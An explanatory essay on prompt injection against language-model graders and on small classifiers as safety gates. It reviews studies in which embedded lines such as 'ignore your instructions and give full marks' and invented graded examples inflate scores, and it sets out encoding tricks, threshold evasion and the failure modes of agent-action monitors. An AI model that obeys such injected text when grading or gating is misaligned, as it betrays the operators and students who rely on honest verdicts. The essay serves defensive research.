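# Prompt injection against language-model graders, and the case for small classifiers as safety gates

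## How a language model grades text, and how that text can interfere

A language-model grader is a language model that an operator prompts to score, compare or approve text from another source, usually another model. Developers turned to graders because human assessment is slow and expensive, and because essays, conversations and the actions of software agents rarely have one right answer that a program could check against. Researchers also call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of it, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

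A grader's prompt has to contain the text to grade, and whoever wrote that text may have put instructions in it. If the grader follows them, the writer has some control over the verdict. One proposed solution is to leave safety decisions to small classifiers, which sort text into fixed categories and take no written instructions.

### One grading prompt

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, uses a typical grading prompt. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. A model might reply with a numeral, or with three paragraphs of anatomy that end with the number spelled out, so a program that compares strings would mark many right answers wrong. The benchmark therefore uses OpenAI's o3-mini to grade every reply.

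The prompt opens with an instruction to use the reference answer to judge whether the response is correct. The question and then the full response follow, each after a label in square brackets. The operator's own text then resumes with a form that asks the grader for the final answer it can extract from the response, the reference answer, a brief explanation, a "yes" or "no" on whether the two answers match, and the confidence that the model under test stated. The instructions forbid the grader to solve the problem itself or argue for a different answer. Software restricts the grader's output to these fields so that the verdict is easy to extract. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that runs the same benchmark with its own grader, defines a model's score as the percentage of answers that the grader judges correct.

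A language-model grader's task is defined entirely by text, so small changes to the text can change the task. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), a study of language models on elementary-school problems, used GPT-4o as a grader and gave it the correct reference answer. GPT-4o still disputed the problem instead of grading the student, until the researchers added an emphatic order not to question the reference answer.

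### One sequence of tokens

A program fills in the grading prompt's template and joins everything into one string. A tokenizer splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes each token of its reply from the entire sequence before it. The model does not receive the response in a separate field. The label in front of the response is ordinary text, which whoever writes the response can also type.

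Developers of chat models also reserve special tokens, called role markers, to show where a system message, user message or tool result begins and ends. They then train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which system messages outrank user messages and both outrank tool results. The markers differ between model families, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents, and some families lack some of them. For example, *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) had to run Google's Gemma 2 without a system prompt because the model's template has no system role.

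The hierarchy can protect a grader only if the operator puts the instructions in one role and the graded text in a lower one. Two published set-ups for the hummingbird benchmark put both in the same role, so only wording separates the operator's text from the candidate's. *Humanity's Last Exam* describes its entire grading template as a system prompt, which would give the candidate's answer the most authoritative role. Grading code from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, leaves the system prompt empty and sends the instructions, question, reference and answer together as a user message.

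Separate roles would give only limited protection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how models internally represent the source of a text. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the model's activations, the numbers that a model computes as it processes each token. Since the passages were identical across roles, the classifier could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the private reasoning of an open model, gpt-oss-20b. The classifier put the probability that the reasoning passages were reasoning at 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with the whole conversation inside user markers.

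So the model relied on the text's style. Three of the models that Ye and colleagues tested also registered user-style text as user text when it arrived as a tool result, with a probability between 79% and 88%. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose with this confusion, from 2% where it was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These were chat models and agents, and a grader with a narrow task and a fixed output form may well behave better. But the experiment explains why a boundary that looks clear in the template can be unclear inside the model.

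### Prompt injection

An embedded instruction is any instruction inside the graded text. Most are harmless, such as a step in a recipe to heat the oven or a request in an email for a reply by Friday. Prompt injection occurs when an embedded instruction causes a language model to deviate from its operator's task. An attacker targeting a grader usually wants only a small change in its output, such as a "yes", a higher number, or a preference for one answer over another.

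The term "prompt injection" had appeared on Twitter in May 2022, and *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) made it standard that September. Willison, a software developer, was responding to a demonstration in which Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and print a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Willison compared this with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a malicious username contains a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but by April 2023 he had concluded that their current architecture made it extremely difficult, if not impossible.

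His post also includes an early example of an injection against something very like a grader. Marco Buono had prompted a language model to inspect a log and report whether a prompt injection had taken place. The log contained an injection and an instruction to report that there was none, and the model reported none.

Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) studied such attacks more systematically and showed that simple handcrafted inputs could misdirect GPT-3. It distinguished goal hijacking, which replaces the model's task with the attacker's, from prompt leaking, which extracts the operator's hidden prompt. According to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the attacks covered 35 applications that could be built on OpenAI's models, and a hijacking counted as a success when the model printed a target phrase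 instead of performing its assigned task.

In these first examples, the attacker typed directly into the application. In 2023, security researchers showed that an attacker without access to the application can put instructions in a web page or email that it retrieves and adds to its prompt. Grading has the same structure, since the operator writes the prompt and a third party, who may have no contact with the operator, writes the graded text. Authors have already hidden instructions in academic papers to try to sway automated reviewers.

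### What a verdict looks like, and what depends on it

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, represents a grader as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the set of texts to assess, C is the context (instructions, criteria and any worked examples), P is the language model, and R is the result. In this notation, prompt injection occurs when the model treats part of X as if it belonged to C. The model can tell the two apart only by what it learned in training.

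R comes in a few formats. *Humanity's Last Exam* uses pass or fail. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built on law exams, uses a number from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, so an answer that covers part of the reference solution gets partial credit. Zheng and colleagues used scores from 1 to 10 and a choice between two answers, with a tie allowed. Both formats remain standard, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives prompt templates for each that differ little from the originals.

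Comparing two answers picks up differences too small to show in a score, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, from 45 pairs for ten models to 4,950 for a hundred. The order of the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed graders two similar answers and then swapped them, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Scoring each answer separately avoids this problem, though Zheng and colleagues expected scores to shift more than comparisons do when the operator changes the grading model.

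Text can also sway a grader without instructing it to do anything. In another test, the team took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and added a rephrased copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are long obsolete, so the percentages should not be applied to current ones. The distinction between padding and instructions still matters, because a grader that ignores every embedded instruction could be swayed by padding.

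The damage from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In a benchmark, it is averaged with hundreds or thousands of others, and someone can grade the answers again later. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and an automatic reward makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The grader's verdict can be that reward, so an undeserved high score can train the model to produce more text like the one that earned it. Al Masoud and colleagues also list filtering training data and monitoring agents' actions as uses of graders. When the verdict immediately decides whether a text or an action is allowed through, the check is a safety gate. Examples include an email filter and a monitor that must approve an agent's command before it runs.

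### Four devices that can serve as a gate

A language model is one way to build a gate. The alternatives can be ranked by how much their verdicts depend on a general ability to read and follow language.

A fixed rule might block every message that contains a sixteen-digit card number or any word on a list. It always gives the same result for the same input, and anyone can inspect it, but a misspelling may be enough to get around it.

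Next comes the small classifier, which is typically an encoder, a neural network that turns a whole text into a list of numbers summarising it. Encoders for this purpose have tens or hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than the models they screen. A final layer converts the summary into one raw score for each label. With two labels, where a is the raw score for "harmful" and b the raw score for "harmless", the usual conversion into a probability is

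p(harmful) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

If a is 2 and b is 0, p is about 0.88. The operator sets a threshold, say 0.8, and the gate blocks every text whose p reaches it. The classifier's developers fixed its task when they trained it on labeled examples, so nobody gives it instructions at the time of use. It can only output a score for each label. An instruction embedded in the text therefore cannot give it a new task, but the words of that instruction are still part of the input and can raise or lower the score like any other words.

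A probe is smaller still, often a single layer, and computes a label from the activations of a larger language model as that model processes the text. The classifier that Ye and colleagues trained to recognise roles was a probe. Probes add very little computation when the larger model is already running. They don't take instructions, but the larger model does, and any text that changes its activations also changes the probe's input. Probes are therefore closer to language models on the scale than their size suggests.

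Language models fine-tuned to classify are at the far end of this range. Developers train them further on labelled examples until they answer with a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", and often call them guard models or simply classifiers. They still work as language models. They take in the text to check, often with a written policy to check it against, as one sequence of tokens, and predict the label as the next token. Fine-tuning may make such a model much less likely to follow an instruction embedded in the text, but the model can still follow one. A claim that "classifiers" resist prompt injection is therefore hard to assess without knowing which kind of classifier it refers to.

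### False passes and false alarms

Any gate or grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a bad text that it accepts, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it rejects or flags. For a benchmark grader, a false pass is a wrong answer marked right, and a false alarm is a right answer marked wrong. False passes can occur without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten mathematics questions with pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it judged an incorrect answer to be correct. Telling it to work out its own solution first reduced the number to 6, and supplying a reference answer reduced it to 3.

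Raising a gate's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful messages through. Suppose that a gate screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At a low threshold, it might catch 90 of the harmful messages and flag 1% of the rest, which makes 10 false passes and 999 false alarms. At a higher threshold, it might catch 70 and flag 0.1% of the rest, which makes 30 false passes and about 100 false alarms. When harmful messages are rare, most of the messages a gate flags are often harmless, even if it flags only a tiny share of the harmless ones. A low rate of false passes means little on its own, because a gate that blocks every message has a rate of zero.

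The operator of a small classifier can change the balance between false alarms and false passes by adjusting its threshold. Adjusting the pass mark does much the same for a grader that returns a score, but for a yes-or-no grader the balance depends mostly on the prompt's wording. *Humanity's Last Exam* instructs its grader to answer "no" if there is any ambiguity, which accepts some false alarms in exchange for fewer false passes. An instruction embedded in the graded text can counteract that wording and push the grader toward a pass.

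Does language models' vulnerability to embedded instructions justify using small classifiers, which don't follow instructions, as safety gates? And is it an equally strong argument against using language models as graders, given that grading often requires knowledge and reasoning that a small classifier lacks?

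## The case for small classifiers as safety gates

The argument moves from a weakness of language models to a choice of device:

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
2. A safety gate reads text from people who want it to fail.
3. A small classifier has no written task that a text could override, and it can return only its labels.
4. The safety gate should therefore be a small classifier.

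The evidence for premise 1 includes experiments by Ye and colleagues, in which models identified the source of a passage more by its style than by its markers. The premise is only that models are not reliable, so a model that resists 99 injections in 100 still satisfies it. The remaining weakness matters more for a gate than for most uses, because a person whose text is refused can rewrite it and try again. Premise 3 is true by construction, because an embedded instruction can change a small classifier's score but not its task.

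### Who holds the position

A few days after his post on GPT-3, Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, called the idea of protecting language models with additional language models "fundamentally flawed". An attacker can target the guard with injected prompts as easily as the model behind it, and nobody can show that an opaque network has no gaps. He argued that even a 1% gap is too much because attackers will search until they find it.

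Willison's objections also apply to small classifiers. The first item on his list of proposals that he says won't work is a first-pass classification of incoming text, and his complaint about opaque models applies to any trained network. He also expected false alarms, since a filter against injections would block people from translating blog posts about injections, including his own. He trusted only an enforced separation of instructions from untrusted text, though he accepted that a 95% effective mitigation might be good enough for some applications.

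Willison has kept this position as the models have improved. In *How to stop AI's lethal trifecta* (2025), he repeated that in application security "99% is a failing grade". In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison (2026) remained unconvinced by AI-based protections, which he considers "non-deterministic by nature", and preferred a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In June he conceded that training seemed to have made injections much harder, after 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, but he saw no guarantee against a more sophisticated attacker. In August Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against auto mode. Willison asked for more independent confirmation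 in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who build and run gates have drawn on these premises to argue for small classifiers. In *GuardNet*, Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) list "architectural immunity" among their detector's advantages, because it maps an input to a label and has no mechanism for interpreting the input as a command. In explaining the term, they claim only reduced exposure to attacks on instruction following. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Prompt Injection Detection at 100,000 Requests Per Day* (2026), argues that language-model graders are themselves open to injection and too slow to check every request, so lightweight classifiers should check every request while language models review a sample of the traffic.

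### Accuracy on ordinary data

A classifier that ignores injected instructions is still of little use as a gate if it can't recognise harmful text. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed comparison. The team sent 9,968 prompts, many of them in several disguised versions, to 16 language models and collected 563,216 prompt-response pairs. Seven graders labelled each response harmful or safe, and the team took the majority label. Five graders were general language models with a grading prompt, and two were versions of LlamaGuard, Meta's language model fine-tuned to classify. The team then trained two encoders from the Ettin family, with 150 million and 400 million parameters, on the majority labels.

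The test used 1,400 items from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks that the team had kept out of training. Four frontier models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered each item under four attack techniques and two sampling settings, which gave 42,899 usable responses. Jeon and colleagues call these models baselines, but the models supplied the responses, and the encoders were compared with the graders.

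Recall is the share of harmful responses that a gate catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The false-alarm rates in the last column are approximate and follow from the published figures.

| Device | Recall | Precision | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate grader | 79% | 74% | 0.767 | 1% |
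| SorryBench grader | 89% | 59% | 0.706 | 3% |
| JailbreakBench grader | 51% | 78% | 0.615 | 1% |
| Ettin, 150 million | 58% | 52% | 0.547 | 2–3% |
| Ettin, 400 million | 85% | 30% | 0.449 | 10% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 34% | 44% | 0.385 | 2% |
| Claude grader | 99% | 19% | 0.319 | 21% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 45% | 24% | 0.309 | 7% |
| StrongReject grader | 90% | 17% | 0.289 | 22% |

Both encoders had a higher F1 than four of the seven graders that had labelled their training data. But the AILuminate grader made fewer false passes and fewer false alarms than the smaller encoder, and the SorryBench grader made fewer of both than the larger one.

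The AILuminate grader had some advantages because it follows the protocol of the benchmark that supplied most of the test and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote about a quarter of the responses. But that model dates from September 2025, and a current one might do better. The correct answers are also somewhat uncertain. Jeon and colleagues write that they took them from the benchmarks, which label prompts rather than responses. Yet judging by their figures, only about 5% of the test counted as harmful, which is strangely low for prompts from two safety benchmarks.

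The encoders were weakest when an attack split a harmful request into innocent parts over several turns, because they saw only the final exchange. The smaller encoder missed 51% of the harmful responses to these attacks, and the larger one missed 12%.

GuardNet is smaller still, with about 47 million parameters. It averages the probabilities from three shallow networks that read a text in both directions. The developers tuned one to raise few false alarms and another to catch as many jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) as possible, and they trained the third on fifteen categories. On 200 prompts that were not in its training data, GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful ones but also flagged 53% of the harmless ones, even with the threshold that worked best for those prompts. Mistral-7B, a small language model, caught 87% and flagged 19%, and Llama-3.1-8B caught 91%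 and flagged 8%. Of two other small language models, Phi-3 flagged 87% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen2.5-7B caught only 28% of the harmful ones. GuardNet's headline F1 of 0.92 comes from 50 prompts that a language model generated, and Neves and colleagues acknowledge that these may repeat publicly known attacks.

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on an embedding model, a general-purpose encoder, to detect harmful prompts. The system first uses fixed patterns to find and decode any Base64, an encoding that turns words into strings of letters and digits. The embedding model, which has 33 million parameters, then converts the prompt into 384 numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the probability of harm. The best of seven classifiers caught 95.9% of harmful prompts with a precision of 95.2%. However, all the harmless prompts came from a single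 dataset, so a classifier could have scored well partly by learning that dataset's style.

The same classifier caught all 60 prompts with a nonsense suffix. It also caught all 100 prompts encoded in Base64, but only 7% of them without the decoding step. It caught none of 60 prompts that wrapped a harmful request in a harmless-looking structure, such as a research scenario, but it caught all 60 when the threshold was lowered from 0.25 to 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts at the lower threshold, which is hard to reconcile with a precision below 100% at 0.25.

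The best evidence for the argument comes from *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026). Liu tested fifteen injection detectors, nearly all small classifiers, against two language-model graders, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on text that an agent's tools return. Liu set every threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless outputs. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking tasks, a 308-million-parameter classifier from Horizon-Labs caught 82% of the injected outputs, while the graders caught 57% and 55%. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the classifier caught 100% and the graders caught 54% and 78%.

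Other classifiers in the same test performed poorly. PIGuard caught 95% of injections on a benchmark called BIPIA, whose inputs were in its training data, but only 2% on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it also blocked a harmless tool message that read "Password updated." ProtectAI v2 raised so many false alarms that it would have stopped 69% of AgentDojo's tasks, whereas the Horizon-Labs classifier would have stopped none. The detectors' ranking on BIPIA had almost no relation to their ranking on AgentDojo. Small classifiers can be good enough on ordinary data, but an operator has to test each one on the kind of text it will screen.

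### Speed, fixed behaviour, audit and thresholds

Small classifiers are much faster. Jeon and colleagues ran their encoders and the 12-billion-parameter LlamaGuard 4 on the same machine with eight graphics processors. Processing eight responses at a time, the smaller encoder handled 245 a second with a median delay of 3.6 milliseconds, while LlamaGuard handled 1.3 a second with a median delay of 718 milliseconds. At the machine's rental price of $22.03 an hour, a million responses would cost about $25 with the encoder and about $4,700 with LlamaGuard.

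These figures probably overstate the gap. LlamaGuard's throughput barely changed between batches of one and batches of 64, which suggests the set-up didn't suit it. It was also one of the graders that the encoders beat on accuracy. Jeon and colleagues did not time the AILuminate and SorryBench graders, which were more accurate than the encoders, so their speed relative to the encoders is unknown.

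The other systems are also fast. GuardNet takes about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than language models on the same hardware, according to Neves and colleagues. Reflex-Guard's advertised time of 37.6 milliseconds excludes some overheads and comes from a slightly less accurate classifier than the one that produced its advertised recall. With the overheads included, its most accurate classifier averaged between 53 and 70 milliseconds. Ahmed and colleagues add that a model small enough to run locally keeps users' prompts away from outside services.

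How much latency matters depends on the application. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), which describes a gate for tool results, argues that a check that adds seconds to every tool call is unusable in an interactive agent. Yet Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic made the default, uses a language model to check actions before they run. For a service that has to screen every message within a fraction of a second, a language model may be too slow, however accurate it is.

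A classifier with fixed weights also gives the same text the same score every time, so Willison's complaint about non-determinism doesn't apply to it. Developers can reproduce a wrong verdict and check that a new version corrects it. Attackers benefit too, because a text that passes once will keep passing until the operator changes the gate.

Some arguments that small classifiers are easy to audit are stronger than others. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that operators can audit a gate independently if it sits outside the main model, but the same is true of a separate language model. Ahmed and colleagues recommend logistic regression as the easiest of their classifiers to interpret. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but its inputs are 384 numbers from the embedding model, none of which has an obvious meaning. The linear classifier in Corll's *The Mirror Design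 Pattern* (2026) is a better example. It assigns weights to short sequences of characters, so an auditor can list the sequences that raised a score. In a test of 524 cases, it caught 96% of the attacks and took under a millisecond per text. Corll notes that such models still struggle to distinguish a text that uses an attack from one that mentions it, which is the problem Willison foresaw with his blog post.

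The last advantage of small classifiers is their adjustable threshold, though a poor choice can greatly reduce performance. GuardNet's F1 on its own 50 prompts was 0.77 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.92 at 0.65. Reflex-Guard went from catching every disguised request to catching none as its threshold rose from 0.03 to 0.07. Language-model graders can also have an adjustable threshold. Liu obtained one by comparing the probabilities that the graders assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the reply, and any operator with access to those probabilities can do the same.

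### Errors inherited from language models

An encoder trained on language models' verdicts may repeat the models' mistakes even if it is immune to instructions. The seven graders used to train Jeon and colleagues' encoders often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.23 overall and 0.10 on requests that an attacker had split into parts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the graders used the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with different rubrics, and their agreement with each other was only 0.03. A majority vote among such graders combines several definitions of harm, and the result may not match any operator's policy.

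Voting removes some of the errors that the graders don't share, which may be how the encoders outperformed four of them. Jeon and colleagues also tried discarding disputed cases, keeping only responses that every grader labeled safe or at least five labeled harmful. This left 307,000 pairs and raised agreement to 0.81. On the test cases where the graders agreed, F1 rose to 0.80 for the smaller encoder and 0.89 for the larger. But those cases were chosen because the graders agreed, so this result can't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

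A stronger reply is that the graders label the training data before anyone deploys the gate, and its later attackers usually had no part in writing that data. Developers have time to check and correct the labels or add human ones. An attacker then has to find any error the classifier inherited from the graders. This reply is weaker if developers keep retraining the classifier on live traffic, because attackers could then plant text aimed at the graders that label it.

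### Rules that the labels do not cover

Operators change their rules, and a language-model gate can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it down. Users of auto mode can add their own rules to the defaults, some of which Willison reproduced. One default rule lets the agent install software packages that a project already lists, provided the agent has not altered the list during the session. A small classifier would need labelled examples of this rule and access to the session history.

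Defenders of small classifiers can reply that retraining takes little compute and that many gates enforce policies that rarely change. *Semalith v1.4* (2026), a classifier with 184 million parameters, has labels for financial regulation because its developers trained it on them, and it still returns a verdict in 11.6 milliseconds. Neves and colleagues raised GuardNet's F1 on unseen prompts from 0.46 to 0.87 by broadening the training data, without changing the architecture. Flexibility also creates a risk under Premise 1, since a gate that accepts new written rules from its operator may also accept them from an attacker.

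Retraining has limits, though. When Neves and colleagues trained a network to distinguish fourteen types of attack from harmless text, its average F1 across the categories was 0.14. Liu gave a small classifier, Sheltron, the user's request along with the tool's output, a use its developers had not documented. Its false alarm rate on AgentDojo rose from 11% to 26% at the default threshold, and its detection rate with false alarms held to 1% fell from 20% to 9%. *Semalith v1.4* reports that its classifier beat Llama-Guard-3-8B on all seven tests of injection and similar attacks but lost on five of six tests of general harm. So retraining works for a narrow and stable question, such as whether a tool's output contains an injection, but much less well when the right verdict depends on what the user asked for.

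### The premise still missing

The conclusion does not follow from the three premises. They establish that an attacker can't give a small classifier a new task, but the attacker can still get past it if some other change to the text lowers the score enough. The argument also requires the premise that, under attack and at an equal false-alarm rate, a small classifier lets less harmful text through than a language model does.

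Liu's experiment comes closest to testing this because every detector had the same false-alarm rate. The best classifier beat both graders, but the graders were small models from 2024, and the attacks were fixed texts from public benchmarks. Liu treats the detection rates as upper bounds because an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would get more through. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) offers some evidence against the premise. It reports that an attack found by search cut an encoder's harm score from 0.95 to below 0.05, while frontier language models, which the search had not targeted, still rated the same text as harmful.

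## The case for capable language-model graders

Defenders of language-model graders can accept that language models do not reliably separate instructions from data and still oppose replacing them with small classifiers. They argue that obeying injected instructions is mostly a defect of weaker models, and that developers are training newer models not to do it. They also argue that small classifiers lack the abilities needed to apply a written rubric and compare an answer with the question and a reference. If both claims hold, replacing a capable grader with a small classifier would permanently reduce accuracy, while the injection problem it was meant to avoid would go away as models improved.

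### What a rubric demands

A study of Estonia's national essay exams shows which parts of grading a simpler system can take over. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) used 1,545 trial exams from ninth- and twelfth-grade students. Two people had scored each essay on nine criteria, worth up to three points each. The researchers gave several GPT and Gemini models the rubric and the essay, but no graded examples. They also trained small statistical models on the human scores, using 108 features such as the number of spelling corrections, word length and vocabulary variety.

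The statistical models matched or beat the language models on the five criteria that concern language, although they had the advantage of predicting fractions of a point. Karjus and colleagues did not use the statistical models for the other four criteria: the title and introduction, the use of sources, the argument, and the conclusion. None of the 108 features measures whether an argument supports its conclusion. An encoder would capture more of an essay's meaning than these features, but it would still need graded essays for every criterion.

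The language models were reasonably accurate but could be lenient. On the ninth-grade essays, GPT-4o's total differed from the average of the two human scores by 2.66 points out of 27. GPT-4.1 scored the twelfth-graders' essays 4.68 points too high on average, and a stricter prompt reduced this only to 4.27. It also gave full marks to 19 of 20 essays it had written, while the two human graders together gave full marks nine times across 764 student essays. An operator can correct consistent leniency by having people grade a sample and adjusting every score to match. This doesn't work against an injection, which raises only the score of the submission that contains it.

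### The Wharton experiment

The main evidence that strong models resist injections while grading comes from *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School study by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026). The study used 72 student papers in four subjects and 72 much longer research papers from SSRN, an online repository. Graders gave each paper 0, 1 or 2 points on each of five criteria (clarity of purpose, structure, evidence, analysis and writing). The team anchored the scores toward the middle of the ten-point scale to leave room for an injection to raise them.

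Each paper appeared in seven versions. One was a control with no injection. Three contained a single sentence, at the beginning, middle or end, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and give full marks. The other three had a long paragraph in the same positions that claimed authority over all earlier instructions, demanded the top score on every criterion, and told the grader not to mention the message.

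Each grader graded seven versions of each of the 144 papers ten times, for a total of 10,080 gradings. The four frontier graders were Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 with reasoning off, and GPT-5.2 with a little reasoning. Together they account for the roughly 40,000 trials the team reports. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, served as a comparison.

Injections raised the scores of the three frontier families by about 2.6 percentage points on average, or a quarter of a point out of ten. They raised GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5's scores barely changed in any condition, and GPT-5.2's changes were too small to matter in practice. But injections at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points.

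Wanjura and colleagues call the average effect negligible for most practical grading, which is fair for Claude and GPT-5.2. It is less reassuring for an operator grading long papers with Gemini 3 Pro, since a whole point out of ten can change a grade. An average rise of 2.6 points could mean that every paper gained a little or that a few gained a lot, and this matters because a cheat cares about the chance of a large gain.

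### Hidden instructions in peer review

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) counted how often peer-review scores rose instead of averaging the changes. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. Each model reviewed the original papers and copies with a hidden instruction at the top, which told it to disregard its instructions and write only a positive review. A human reader saw harmless text there, but software that extracted the file's text would find the instruction.

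The researchers then took the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the injection. They counted how many scored higher with it, and how many reached 8, which they treat as the acceptance threshold. The ranges below cover the study's three conference years.

| Model | Release | Score rose | Reached 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 26–96% | 26–94% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | April 2025 | 12–59% | 12–58% |
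| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 10–20% | 7–8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 8–22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 7–13% | 0–5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 9–13% | 0–8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | June 2025 | 75–77% | 65–71% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | December 2025 | 73–74% | 63–69% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 74–79% | 63–71% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 36–78% | 25–68% |

OpenAI's small models fit the claim that developers are training the weakness out, since the rate at which their scores reached 8 fell from as much as 94% to zero in under two years. But a model's size and age alone don't explain the weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, their developers' smaller models, both resisted well. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the newest model in the study, did no better than a Gemini model from eleven months earlier. How a developer trained a model family seems to matter most, and a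 newer release is not necessarily a safer grader.

Some of the low figures are partly due to strict grading. GPT-5.4-mini scored at least 99% of papers below 8 before any injection, so many of them needed a large increase to reach 8. Some of the small rises may also be ordinary variation, since hosted models can give slightly different scores for the same text. Llama-3.3-70B is missing from the table because it was so lenient that it gave 8 or more to over 93% of papers without any injection, which left at most about 20 papers a year to test.

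Li, Xiong and colleagues also report that injections made reviews less critical. Even for GPT-5.4, about a third of the reviews contained fewer negative remarks after the injection. That figure is hard to interpret without a second review of each unaltered paper, because two reviews of the same unaltered paper would also differ in their number of negative remarks.

### Short answers and school essays

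Graders did worse in a study of short exam answers. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, collected 100 real student answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five models graded the answers with and without three kinds of attack. The first used hand-written instructions, such as to ignore the rubric. The second used an instruction that another language model had refined over several rounds. The third added 32 invented grading examples, without any instruction, in which every answer received full marks whatever its quality.

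On average, 56.9% of attacks raised the score. The first two attacks raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores in fewer than 10% of cases, but the invented graded examples did so far more often. Operators often include graded examples in a prompt to show the model how to apply a rubric, so invented ones look like a normal part of the task. Training a model to disregard commands from untrusted text may not protect it against these examples, because they need not contain any commands.

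A warning in the grader's prompt helped somewhat and changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. With the warning in place, hand-written instructions still raised 54% of GPT-5-mini's scores and 56% of Gemini-3-Flash's, but only 3% of Claude's. The invented examples still raised 40% of Claude's scores. These rates count any increase. On average, hand-written instructions raised GPT-5-mini's scores by about a tenth of the scale and lowered Claude's slightly.

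Karjus and colleagues also tried an injection on 100 of the ninth-grade essays. They added one sentence to the end of each essay, telling GPT-4.1 to override its grading instructions and award the maximum. The grading prompt had no protection against injections. The essays gained an average of 6.43 points out of 27, with gains ranging from 2 to 16. GPT-4.1 normally gave ninth-graders about 18 points, so the average gain was roughly 70% of the 9 or so points still available. The researchers describe this as a small investigation, and it covers one model from April 2025.

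### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains much, but not all, of the difference between these studies. GPT-5-mini raised its scores for 10–20% of the low-scoring conference papers but, even after a warning, for more than half of the exam answers. The arrangement of the prompt may be one reason. Li, Xiong and colleagues put the reviewing instructions in the higher-ranking system prompt, while Li, Filippov and colleagues inserted the student's answer in the middle of the grading prompt. In the Estonian experiment the essay came last, so the injected sentence was the last thing GPT-4.1 read before giving a score in each of the nine separate gradings.

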